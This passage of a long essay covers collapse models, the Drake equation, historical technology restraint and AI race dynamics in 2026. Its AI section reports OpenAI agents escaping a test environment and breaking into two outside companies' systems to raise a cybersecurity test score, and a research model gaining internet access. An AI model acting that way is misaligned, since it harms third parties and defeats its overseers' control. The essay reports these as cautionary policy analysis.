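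The model also rules out permanent collapse, because the society is always active again within about a century, however bad the catastrophe. Seven of the ten futures always collapse, but this does not imply a 70% chance of collapse, because nobody has estimated how likely each future is.

### When innovation never stops

A different model puts technology at the centre. Princepe, Quiñinao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the conditions for sustainability with open-ended innovation*, which they revised in 2026, asked whether a finite planet can support endless invention. Their model has a population, an environment that regrows when people leave it alone, and a stream of random inventions. People adopt an invention only if

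a(N − L) > b(E₀ − E)

Here N is the population, L is the number of people working with existing technologies, E₀ is the undamaged environment and E is its present state. The number a measures how productively the invention uses labour, and b measures how much it depends on natural resources. The left side is what spare workers can contribute, and the right side is what the damaged environment can no longer provide.

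If each new technology adds a lot to population growth, there are always more spare workers. Their labour makes up for the damaged environment, so even inventions that need many resources catch on. Old technologies stay in use beside the new ones, and the environment runs down. If the population levels off, almost everybody already has work. An invention can then succeed only if it needs few natural resources, and it drives out older technologies that need more. The environment recovers even though people keep inventing.

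The society's outcome depends on α, labour productivity divided by the technology's effect on population growth. In the main simulations, the environment recovers when α is above 15. Between 10 and 15, the environment is gradually exhausted while the population keeps growing, and each doubling of the number of inventions halves what is left of the environment. Below 10, the environment is exhausted first, and then the population grows towards infinity in a finite time. The middle outcome disappears if extracting resources does not become harder as they run out.

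Making technologies cleaner improves the environment only gradually and does not move the society across these boundaries. Princepe and colleagues also simulated a society in which α rises as technology advances, as it might when productivity grows and birth rates fall. The environment first deteriorated and then recovered. Birth rates have fallen in this way in many industrial countries, but researchers still dispute whether these countries' environments generally recover as they grow richer.

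This outlook is more hopeful than that of World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, but it rests on the generous assumptions that labour can always replace natural resources and that nature has no tipping point beyond which it stops regrowing. The model also has no separate measure of how much each person consumes, although people in rich countries with few children often consume a great deal. None of the model's inventions can cause a sudden catastrophe, so a real society could reach the model's best outcome and still destroy itself with a weapon.

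### The silence of the sky

Simulations would be easier to trust if astronomers could compare them with civilisations on other planets, but they have found none. Some researchers treat the lack of detections as evidence that technological civilisations do not last.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, use a version of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many civilisations exist at one time:

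N = P × f × L / 5,000,000,000

P is the number of habitable planets in the galaxy, f is the share that ever produce a technological civilisation, and L is how many years such a civilisation lasts. The last number in the formula is roughly how many years a planet like Earth can support life.

If there are a million habitable planets and every one eventually produces a civilisation (f = 1), the number of civilisations existing at any time, N, is L/5,000, where L is their typical lifespan in years. If L were much longer than 5,000 years, several civilisations should exist at once, and we might expect to have noticed one. Rahvar and Rouhani conclude that, on these assumptions, the typical lifespan is at most about 5,000 years, which they call a constraint rather than a prediction.

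The limit depends heavily on f, which nobody knows. If one habitable planet in a hundred produces a civilisation, the limit rises to 500,000 years. If only one in a million does, it rises to five billion years, which is as long as the planet stays habitable, so we can learn nothing about lifespans from the silence. The number of habitable planets is also uncertain. The paper cites an estimate of about 10,000 to 7.4 million, which gives a limit between 500,000 years and about 700 years even if f is 1.

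Chance further weakens the limit on how long civilisations last. If they arise independently and the average number of others is one, there is still a 37% chance that none exists now. Even a perfect search that found nobody would therefore rule out only lifespans above about 15,000 years, rather than 5,000, with 95% confidence.

Actual searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible radio signals. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) compared the range of possible signals with the Earth's oceans and calculated that large searches had covered the equivalent of a hot tub or a small swimming pool. *A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array* (2020) reported covering about two parts in 10¹⁶ of the range, nearly a hundred times the previous best but still equivalent to only about 270 cubic metres of the oceans.

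Rahvar and Rouhani go too far when they argue that radio signals now reaching Earth give a complete record of the galaxy over the past 100,000 years. Astronomers see each star at only one moment in its past. If a civilisation 50,000 light years away broadcast for only a thousand years, its signals would take only a thousand years to pass Earth, and may have done so during the Stone Age. Rahvar and Rouhani themselves write that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist without ever detecting one another.

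Blanco and colleagues suggest that repeated collapse could explain the silence, since a civilisation is hard to detect while it is dormant. But even their lowest duty cycle, 0.38, would cut the number of active civilisations by less than two thirds, which is small compared with the uncertainty in f. A dormant civilisation may also leave traces. Some industrial gases would stay in its planet's atmosphere for tens of thousands of years, and satellites in high orbits could last as long. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) recommends looking for old artefacts in our own solar system, because their makers need not have lived at the same time as us.

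Civilisations might also last a long time but be hard to detect. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) argues that rapid progress could make a civilisation's signals undetectable soon after it starts sending them. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), technology may instead have limits, so that civilisations produce little that others could detect and have little reason to explore the galaxy. In three of the ten futures for Earth, people or machines have cleaned the air so thoroughly that it looks as it did before farming began. An astronomer on another planet who studied only Earth's atmosphere would then find signs of life but not of industry.

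Even with a reliable limit on the average lifespan, we would know little about how long any one civilisation will last. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, point out that lifespans probably vary widely and that humanity may not be typical. If the average were 5,000 years, as many as one civilisation in 200 could still last a million years. We also cannot use the silence to distinguish between Wong and Bartlett's two outcomes, because civilisations would be quiet whether they burned out or chose to stop expanding.

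## Whether a society can hold a technology back while rivals exist

A civilisation that chose to stop expanding, or to leave a dangerous invention alone, would have to keep to that choice for centuries while others could choose differently. People have tried this several times, although some of the best-known examples look weaker now that historians have checked them.

### The technological completion conjecture

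Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed the *technological completion conjecture*, which states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions can change which capabilities come first, but Bostrom expects people to develop neglected ones anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding make the direct route very easy.

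Suppose 200 states have all renounced a technology, but each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of developing it anyway. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 86%.

The conjecture could be false if a technology were physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. It could also be false because of restraint, if people continued research but never developed something important that they were able to develop.

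In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg thinks the important question is whether an advanced civilisation can get any significant capability that it, or a small group within it, wants. Sandberg acknowledges that no civilisation could build every possible machine, but thinks this limit hardly matters. It exists because the number of possible designs is so large. With 100 kinds of part, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to arrange 50 parts in a row, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

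Bostrom's conjecture sets no deadline, so a long delay cannot refute it. It also leaves open whether people will use a capability once they have it. A society that delayed a weapon for 300 years, or built it and never used it, might survive even if the conjecture is true.

### Japan and the gun

The most famous story of restraint comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises it. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and by 1575 one army had 10,000 gunners. After the Tokugawa family united the country in the early 1600s, the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, objected to a weapon that let peasants with little training kill expert swordsmen. The shogunate, or military government, took control of gunmaking and allowed very little of it. Guns fell out of use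 until American warships arrived in 1853.

Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology and that an economy can prosper without growing. Watt doubted that the example of a closed feudal country during a long peace proved the first claim, and he could not see how it proved the second.

Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up the gun. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that a 1588 order to disarm villagers was aimed mainly at swords, which showed who belonged to the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving boar and deer away from crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639. The whole country may have had 150,000 to 200,000 guns.

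The main thing the Japanese gave up was shooting one another. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it considered him selfish. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water.

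They also largely stopped improving their guns for two centuries, though they never gave them up. Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, reports that the main firearm in 1840 was still a matchlock, fired with a burning cord and almost unchanged since the 1540s. Officials had known about flintlocks since 1643, but samurai thought them less accurate because the blow of the flint disturbed their aim. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made nearly 3,900 guns in 1653 and only a small fraction of that by 1700.

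Historians disagree about whether the government caused this. The blogger lupusyonderboy quotes both sides in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Peter Lorge thinks peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation, which kept regional lords from arming. Both could be right, since peace reduces demand for guns and restrictions reduce supply.

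A lord who armed in secret could hope to challenge the shogunate. According to MLIT, Japan's ministry for land and transport, the lord of Sendai sent craftsmen to learn from the gunsmiths of Kunitomo without telling the shogunate. He then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century. To discourage rebellion, the shogunate held lords' wives and heirs hostage in the capital, Edo, and guards on the main roads searched for smuggled guns. Sendai's cheating did not set off an arms race, probably because the shogunate was strong enough to deal with any single lord. Within Japan, the shogunate was in effect the kind of authority that Bostrom thinks the world may need.

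No such authority governed both Japan and foreign countries. Isolation helped only because no foreign country tried to invade. Britain's victory over China in 1842 showed how dangerous modern weapons had become. By then a Nagasaki official, Takashima Shuhan, had bought Dutch guns and trained about 300 men to use them. The shogunate's officials admired his demonstration in 1841, but arrested him a year later for acting without permission.

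Japan's rulers had restrained the use of guns for more than 200 years, but that restraint ended within about 15 years of the arrival of four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry in 1853. The Tokyo Metropolitan Library's *The Great Edo Metropolis* records that the shogunate began building gun batteries in Edo Bay that August and finished them the following April. Romanchev's figures imply that Japan imported between 517,000 and 607,000 small arms from 1863 to 1869, about three times its old stock. The Japanese used them mainly against one another, in the civil war that brought down the shogunate in 1868.

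### Tikopia's steady population

The people of Tikopia, a Pacific island of about five square kilometres, limited their population rather than a weapon. They still faced a version of the same problem, because a family with more children than its neighbours would have more workers and a stronger claim to land.

The islanders got rid of their pigs around 1600 and took steps to prevent overpopulation, according to The Overpopulation Project's *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population?*. Some methods were mild, such as contraception and telling young men not to marry, but others were brutal. Women ended pregnancies by placing hot stones on their stomachs, and fathers could decide to have a newborn killed. Chiefs banished offenders to sea. Some people killed themselves, most often by swimming away from the island.

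On such a small island, neighbours would soon have noticed a family that ignored the rules. The system seems to have lasted about three centuries, until missionaries and colonial officials suppressed the harsher practices. The population then grew from about 1,300 in 1929 to about 1,750 in 1952, shortly before cyclones brought famine.

Nobody counted Tikopia's people before the twentieth century, so the claim that their numbers were steady for centuries rests largely on archaeology and on the customs that later visitors described. Distance also protected the island from larger societies, though canoes sometimes came from other islands. Modern contraception would make keeping a population steady far less cruel, but it would not protect a society from larger ones.

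### What modern agreements ask of their members

Since the Second World War, governments have tried to hold back several technologies while remaining rivals in other ways. The reward for cheating and the chance of being caught vary widely:

| Restraint | In force or observed since | What a cheat could gain | How others could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons | 1975 | A weapon its rivals had given up | Spies and defectors, since there are no inspectors |
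| No further spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | Protection from a stronger enemy | Inspectors, satellites and spies |
| No nuclear test explosions | 1990s | Better or more reliable warheads | Earthquake sensors and air samples |
| No ozone-destroying chemicals | 1989 | Cheaper foam and refrigeration | Air samples |
| No human reproductive cloning | Late 1990s | A child for the parents, but little for a state | Doctors, journalists and genetic tests |

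### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. It gave up little that it needed, since it could already destroy any enemy with nuclear weapons. The other members of the Biological Weapons Convention also promised not to develop, make or keep such weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

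Around 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

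The cheating therefore lasted almost 20 years, whereas inspectors in the hypothetical arms race described earlier had to catch a cheat within three years. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived, and nearly every country now belongs to it. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons still limits their spread, though the risk appears to be growing. The convention has no inspectors, and adding them would help but could not guarantee compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, yet Syria used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, four years after joining.

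### Nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not come into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and India, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of these countries have nevertheless behaved as if the treaty applied. The last confirmed Soviet test was in 1990, the last American one in 1992 and the last Chinese one in 1996. At the start of 2026, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

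Large nuclear tests are hard to hide, because a worldwide network of sensors can detect even fairly small explosions. The United States also has a selfish reason not to resume testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so China would probably learn more if both resumed. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to restart, although his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

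The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. Sandberg points out that governments failed to keep the basic science secret. They were better at restricting materials and equipment, and he credits political pressure more than law. American protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs.

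Nuclear restraint has kept most countries from obtaining nuclear weapons, but the strongest states have not given theirs up. Four of the nine nuclear powers built their weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The other five still have their arsenals under the treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

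### Why it was easier to give up CFCs and cloning

A factory that kept using ozone-destroying chemicals could undercut its competitors, but the chemicals gave no country a military advantage over another. The Montreal Protocol further reduced the incentive to cheat by restricting trade in these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined and by setting up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

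Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were using the chemical illegally. The Chinese authorities acted, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could continue recovering even though the breach took about six years to expose, but a similar delay in detecting a weapon that could decide a war would be far too long.

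Human reproductive cloning offers even less reason to cheat. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being. Sandberg attributes this simply to very low demand. Cloning was also inefficient, with Dolly the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and infertile couples have other ways to have children.

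Rules alone might not have been enough if demand had been higher. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although many scientists thought the procedure far too risky. One determined researcher could do this without state help. That same year, another Chinese team reported cloning two monkeys, which suggests human cloning is becoming easier.

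### Maas's sample of abandoned technologies

Well-known cases may mislead us about how often people hold a technology back. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many others for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust" and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. If the count includes the nine current nuclear powers, 71% to 76% of the programmes left no arsenal that exists today.

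Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back because they remember the weapons that were built, while cancelled projects get little attention or remain secret. People may also assume that a cancelled weapon could never have worked. He finds that in a few cases governments held back because they were worried about risks, treaties or public opinion.

Maas's method can create the opposite bias. A search for abandoned technologies will find plenty, but it can't show how common restraint is unless it also counts similar technologies that went ahead. Many of his examples also involve no decision to avoid danger. Weavers worked for thousands of years without the flying shuttle, a device introduced in 1733 to speed up their work, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had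 banned them. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish.

Examples of long bans from the distant past need particular care. Maas lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, but Enomoto's evidence contradicts this. Sandberg mentions two other popular examples, the Ottoman ban on printing and China's bans on overseas trade, but warns that historians dispute how long they lasted and what effect they had. Most of Maas's military examples date from the 1940s or later, too recent to show whether restraint can last a century.

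### Conditions for lasting restraint

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, when few people want it, as with human cloning, or when one authority decides and enforces the rules, as in Tokugawa Japan. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. Biological weapons meet none of the conditions for a successful ban well, because a laboratory can be small and a government may see a large reward in being the only one to have them.

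The cases here also suggest that those who hold back need another way to get what the technology would have given them. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs, and many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones.

Few military agreements are old enough to show whether restraint can last a century. In 1868 a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding bullets, but fighter pilots fired them during the First World War. In 1925 governments agreed not to use poison gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia ten years later, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Britain and Germany did not use it on the battlefield during the Second World War, partly because each expected the other to retaliate. Japan's limits on firearms lasted longer, but only while no foreign power was threatening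 to attack. None of these cases shows armed rivals holding back a militarily valuable technology for a century without a serious breach.

These cases also don't count strongly against Bostrom's conjecture, because governments and companies mostly restricted the use of technologies that somebody already had, or limited how many countries had them. Human cloning is the only capability in the table that nobody is known to have obtained, and Dolly the sheep was cloned only about 30 years ago.

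Sandberg expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, even if they are banned. The Soviet case supports him, since even a programme with tens of thousands of employees stayed largely hidden for years, and a small laboratory would be much harder to find. His pessimism is less justified for weapons that need rare materials and large factories, because controls on these have kept most countries from building nuclear weapons for more than half a century.

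## Competition and restraint in AI development since 2025

AI would be harder for governments to control than nuclear bombs but easier than engineered pathogens. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. The companies that train these models are openly racing one another. If competition pushes technology forward whatever people want, we would expect these companies to keep going even when their own leaders would like to slow down, and any company that slows down to lose ground.

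### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

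If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With an e of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is the most it can afford against a rival that takes no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. Extra teams make the race closer on average. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

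| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

Knowing how close the race is makes it more dangerous. In the model, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 both take full precautions if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The earlier case for inspections is consistent with this, because those inspectors reported whether a rival had built a weapon, while these teams learn how far behind the rival is.

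The model is purely theoretical. It has a single finishing line, no government, and no small accidents that a team could learn from before the large one. Real companies release one AI system after another and can change their precautions between releases.

### How fast the leaders are moving

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding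 Up the Teams Building AI*.

The share due to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour includes work by AI, and computing means the computing power available for experiments. If AI effectively doubles the labour and the company also doubles its computing, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and sees this as a reason to regulate computing power for research. This would be convenient for a regulator, who can count chips much more easily than ideas.

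Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Competition thus gave the company a reason to withhold evidence of how fast AI development was moving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

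A company considering waiting also has to think about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

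If these gaps hold, a company that kept a dangerous model to itself for a year would probably see an equivalent on the internet well before the year ended, and nobody could recall it. Waiting would still leave a few months to repair software that the model could attack. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the leaders may have more time than his figures suggest. The figures also cover only a period when the leaders kept moving, so they do not show how fast the followers would advance if the leaders stopped.

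### Restraint in 2026

Despite this pressure, companies and governments held back several times in 2026:

| Restraint | Who bore the cost | Who could check | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, June | Anthropic | The government | OpenAI limited one release at the government's request |
| OpenAI paused some training, announced in August | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
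| OpenAI paused its most capable models, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI and its customers | OpenAI | No |
| The United States and China discussed AI, September and November | Nobody yet | Nobody | Neither had anything specific to follow |

In June Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of two outside companies while trying to raise the agents' score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no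 laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

Such statements suggest that the companies are in a stag hunt and mainly fear being second. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to slow down, so its actions when they carry on are better evidence than its statements.

OpenAI slowed down on its own. In August it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold and that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, so a rival that skipped it could do up to a fifth more work with the same chips.

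Anthropic did not follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies that month. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down. By early December the companies had not announced a joint pause.

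OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Anthropic published the safety report for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, at about the same time.

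Also in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed the company by roughly a month.

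These decisions count against the strongest version of the competition argument, because a leading company accepted delays that its main rival did not. But the delays were short and partly in OpenAI's own interest. Another break-in could have been very expensive, and companies compete for researchers as well as customers. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, argues that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A year-long pause with no recent accident to justify it would be a much harder test of restraint.

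### Governments as referees

A government can stop every company within its territory. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes how the United States began to do so. An executive order in June set up a voluntary arrangement that gives officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

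This system addresses a company's fear that its American rivals will carry on if it holds back, as the Tokugawa shogunate once addressed the same fear among Japanese lords. It does nothing about a model that a Chinese company has already put online. In November, according to The Information, the administration refused to release details of how it tests models, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system works.

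In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography after the companies' models found new weaknesses in it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings. The main rivals at least acted together, although nobody outside the companies can verify what they are withholding.

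The United States and China have so far only talked about restraint. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such promise in any written statement from the talks. An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. To slow the race, however, each side would need access to something like the other's data centres, and neither has offered it.

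### Losing control without a takeover

Competition could also cause humans to lose control even if every company built its AI safely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers some reason to listen to them. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have much less reason to serve people.

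People might eventually lose all influence over the institutions that feed them, even if nobody planned it and no AI system ever rebelled. This outcome is close to Assadi's evolutionary future, and each step towards it makes the next more likely. A company that makes its AI wait for human managers reacts more slowly than its competitors and loses business. As people earn less from work, the government comes to depend on taxes from companies that run AI, so it has more to gain by pleasing those companies than by pleasing voters. The companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying and persuasive media, which makes it harder for voters to change the rules.

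The process is partly visible inside the laboratories. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and a rival that insisted on human programmers would now struggle to keep up. But people at Anthropic still decide what to build. The theory requires people to hand over these decisions as well as the work, which is a larger step.

One reply is that people can own AI systems as well as compete with them. If the systems do what their owners ask, a shareholder who no longer works can have her systems invest, bargain and follow politics for her, much as rich people now use lawyers. This helps only people who own something, and it may not help them for ever. Systems that reinvest everything, like the pure workers in Bostrom's world of digital minds, would outgrow those that pay for a family's comfort.

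Another reply is that a slow process gives voters time to react. While they still have the power, they could tax AI companies, share out the proceeds and reserve certain decisions for people. Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, because their governments can also raise money without much help from most citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil in 1969, but it already had strong institutions, and many oil states without them have been autocracies. Even Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show how a government would behave if it did not need them at all.

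### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They believe that if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply to people who think such a race cannot be stopped.

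Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments routinely restrict technologies, often more than the two of them would like. The United States licenses hairdressers, and no private company may enrich uranium without oversight. A ban on advanced AI research could be narrow, because hardly anyone has racks of the best AI chips at home. People could go on using today's chatbots, and medical AI could continue under supervision. Inspectors would monitor the chips and data centres, and better inspection methods would let governments safely allow more uses. Yudkowsky and Soares would also build emergency switches into the chips, although they admit that these would not be enough if a dangerous system gave no warning.

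Most of their examples, such as training requirements for hairdressers, involve little rivalry between states because breaking the rules brings no military advantage. They answer the competition argument by saying that nobody would win a race to build superintelligence. The earlier prisoner's dilemma can be adapted to show what would follow if governments accepted this. A state got 4 by building a weapon alone and 3 if both states held back. Suppose that building a superintelligence has a probability q of killing everyone, an outcome worth 0. Building it alone is then worth 4(1 − q) on average, which is less than 3 if q is above 25%. Above that level the race becomes a stag hunt, and inspections that reassure both sides can end it. A government that puts q at 10% expects 3.6 from building alone and will still want to cheat.

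So the proposal depends on what governments believe about the danger, as Yudkowsky and Soares recognise. They think the main obstacle is that people do not understand the threat. But many AI researchers understand the argument and still put the risk much lower, and a verified treaty would not by itself persuade a state that shared those researchers' view.

### Police state or ordinary regulation

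A halt would also have to last. The writer Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite halt would probably need a worldwide police state to keep it from failing in the long run. Research could move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms might one day let people train a forbidden system on a home computer. The AI researcher Nora Belrose worries that a global government strong enough to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny.

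The history of nuclear power suggests that a halt to AI development might be fairly uneventful. Regulation and rising costs made new reactors unattractive in the United States, and none first approved after 1978 began operating until 2023. American society carried on much as before, without secret reactors or a police state. Advanced research tends to depend on a few places with skilled people, investors and customers, and it does not easily move abroad when one of them closes. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. If a ban removed the profits from AI, much of the talent and money would go to other fields, and algorithms would improve more slowly.

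Nuclear power is an easier case, though, because giving it up does not expose a country to conquest and nobody can copy a reactor over the internet. The two sides also disagree about how fast algorithms would improve under a ban. Suppose a forbidden system needs 100,000 advanced chips today. If better algorithms halve that number every year, one chip will be enough in about 17 years, and inspectors will have to search homes and offices. If a ban slows the improvement to one halving every five years, reaching that point will take about 83 years. Even if chips never improved, each halving would have to take at least 60 years for inspections of large data centres to be enough for a thousand years.

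Ordinary regulation could plausibly hold AI back for several decades, and there are precedents for that. To keep a ban for a thousand years, a society would have to persuade every new generation to support it. A police state would have the same problem with each new generation of its own officials, unless it used AI to lock in its founders' values.
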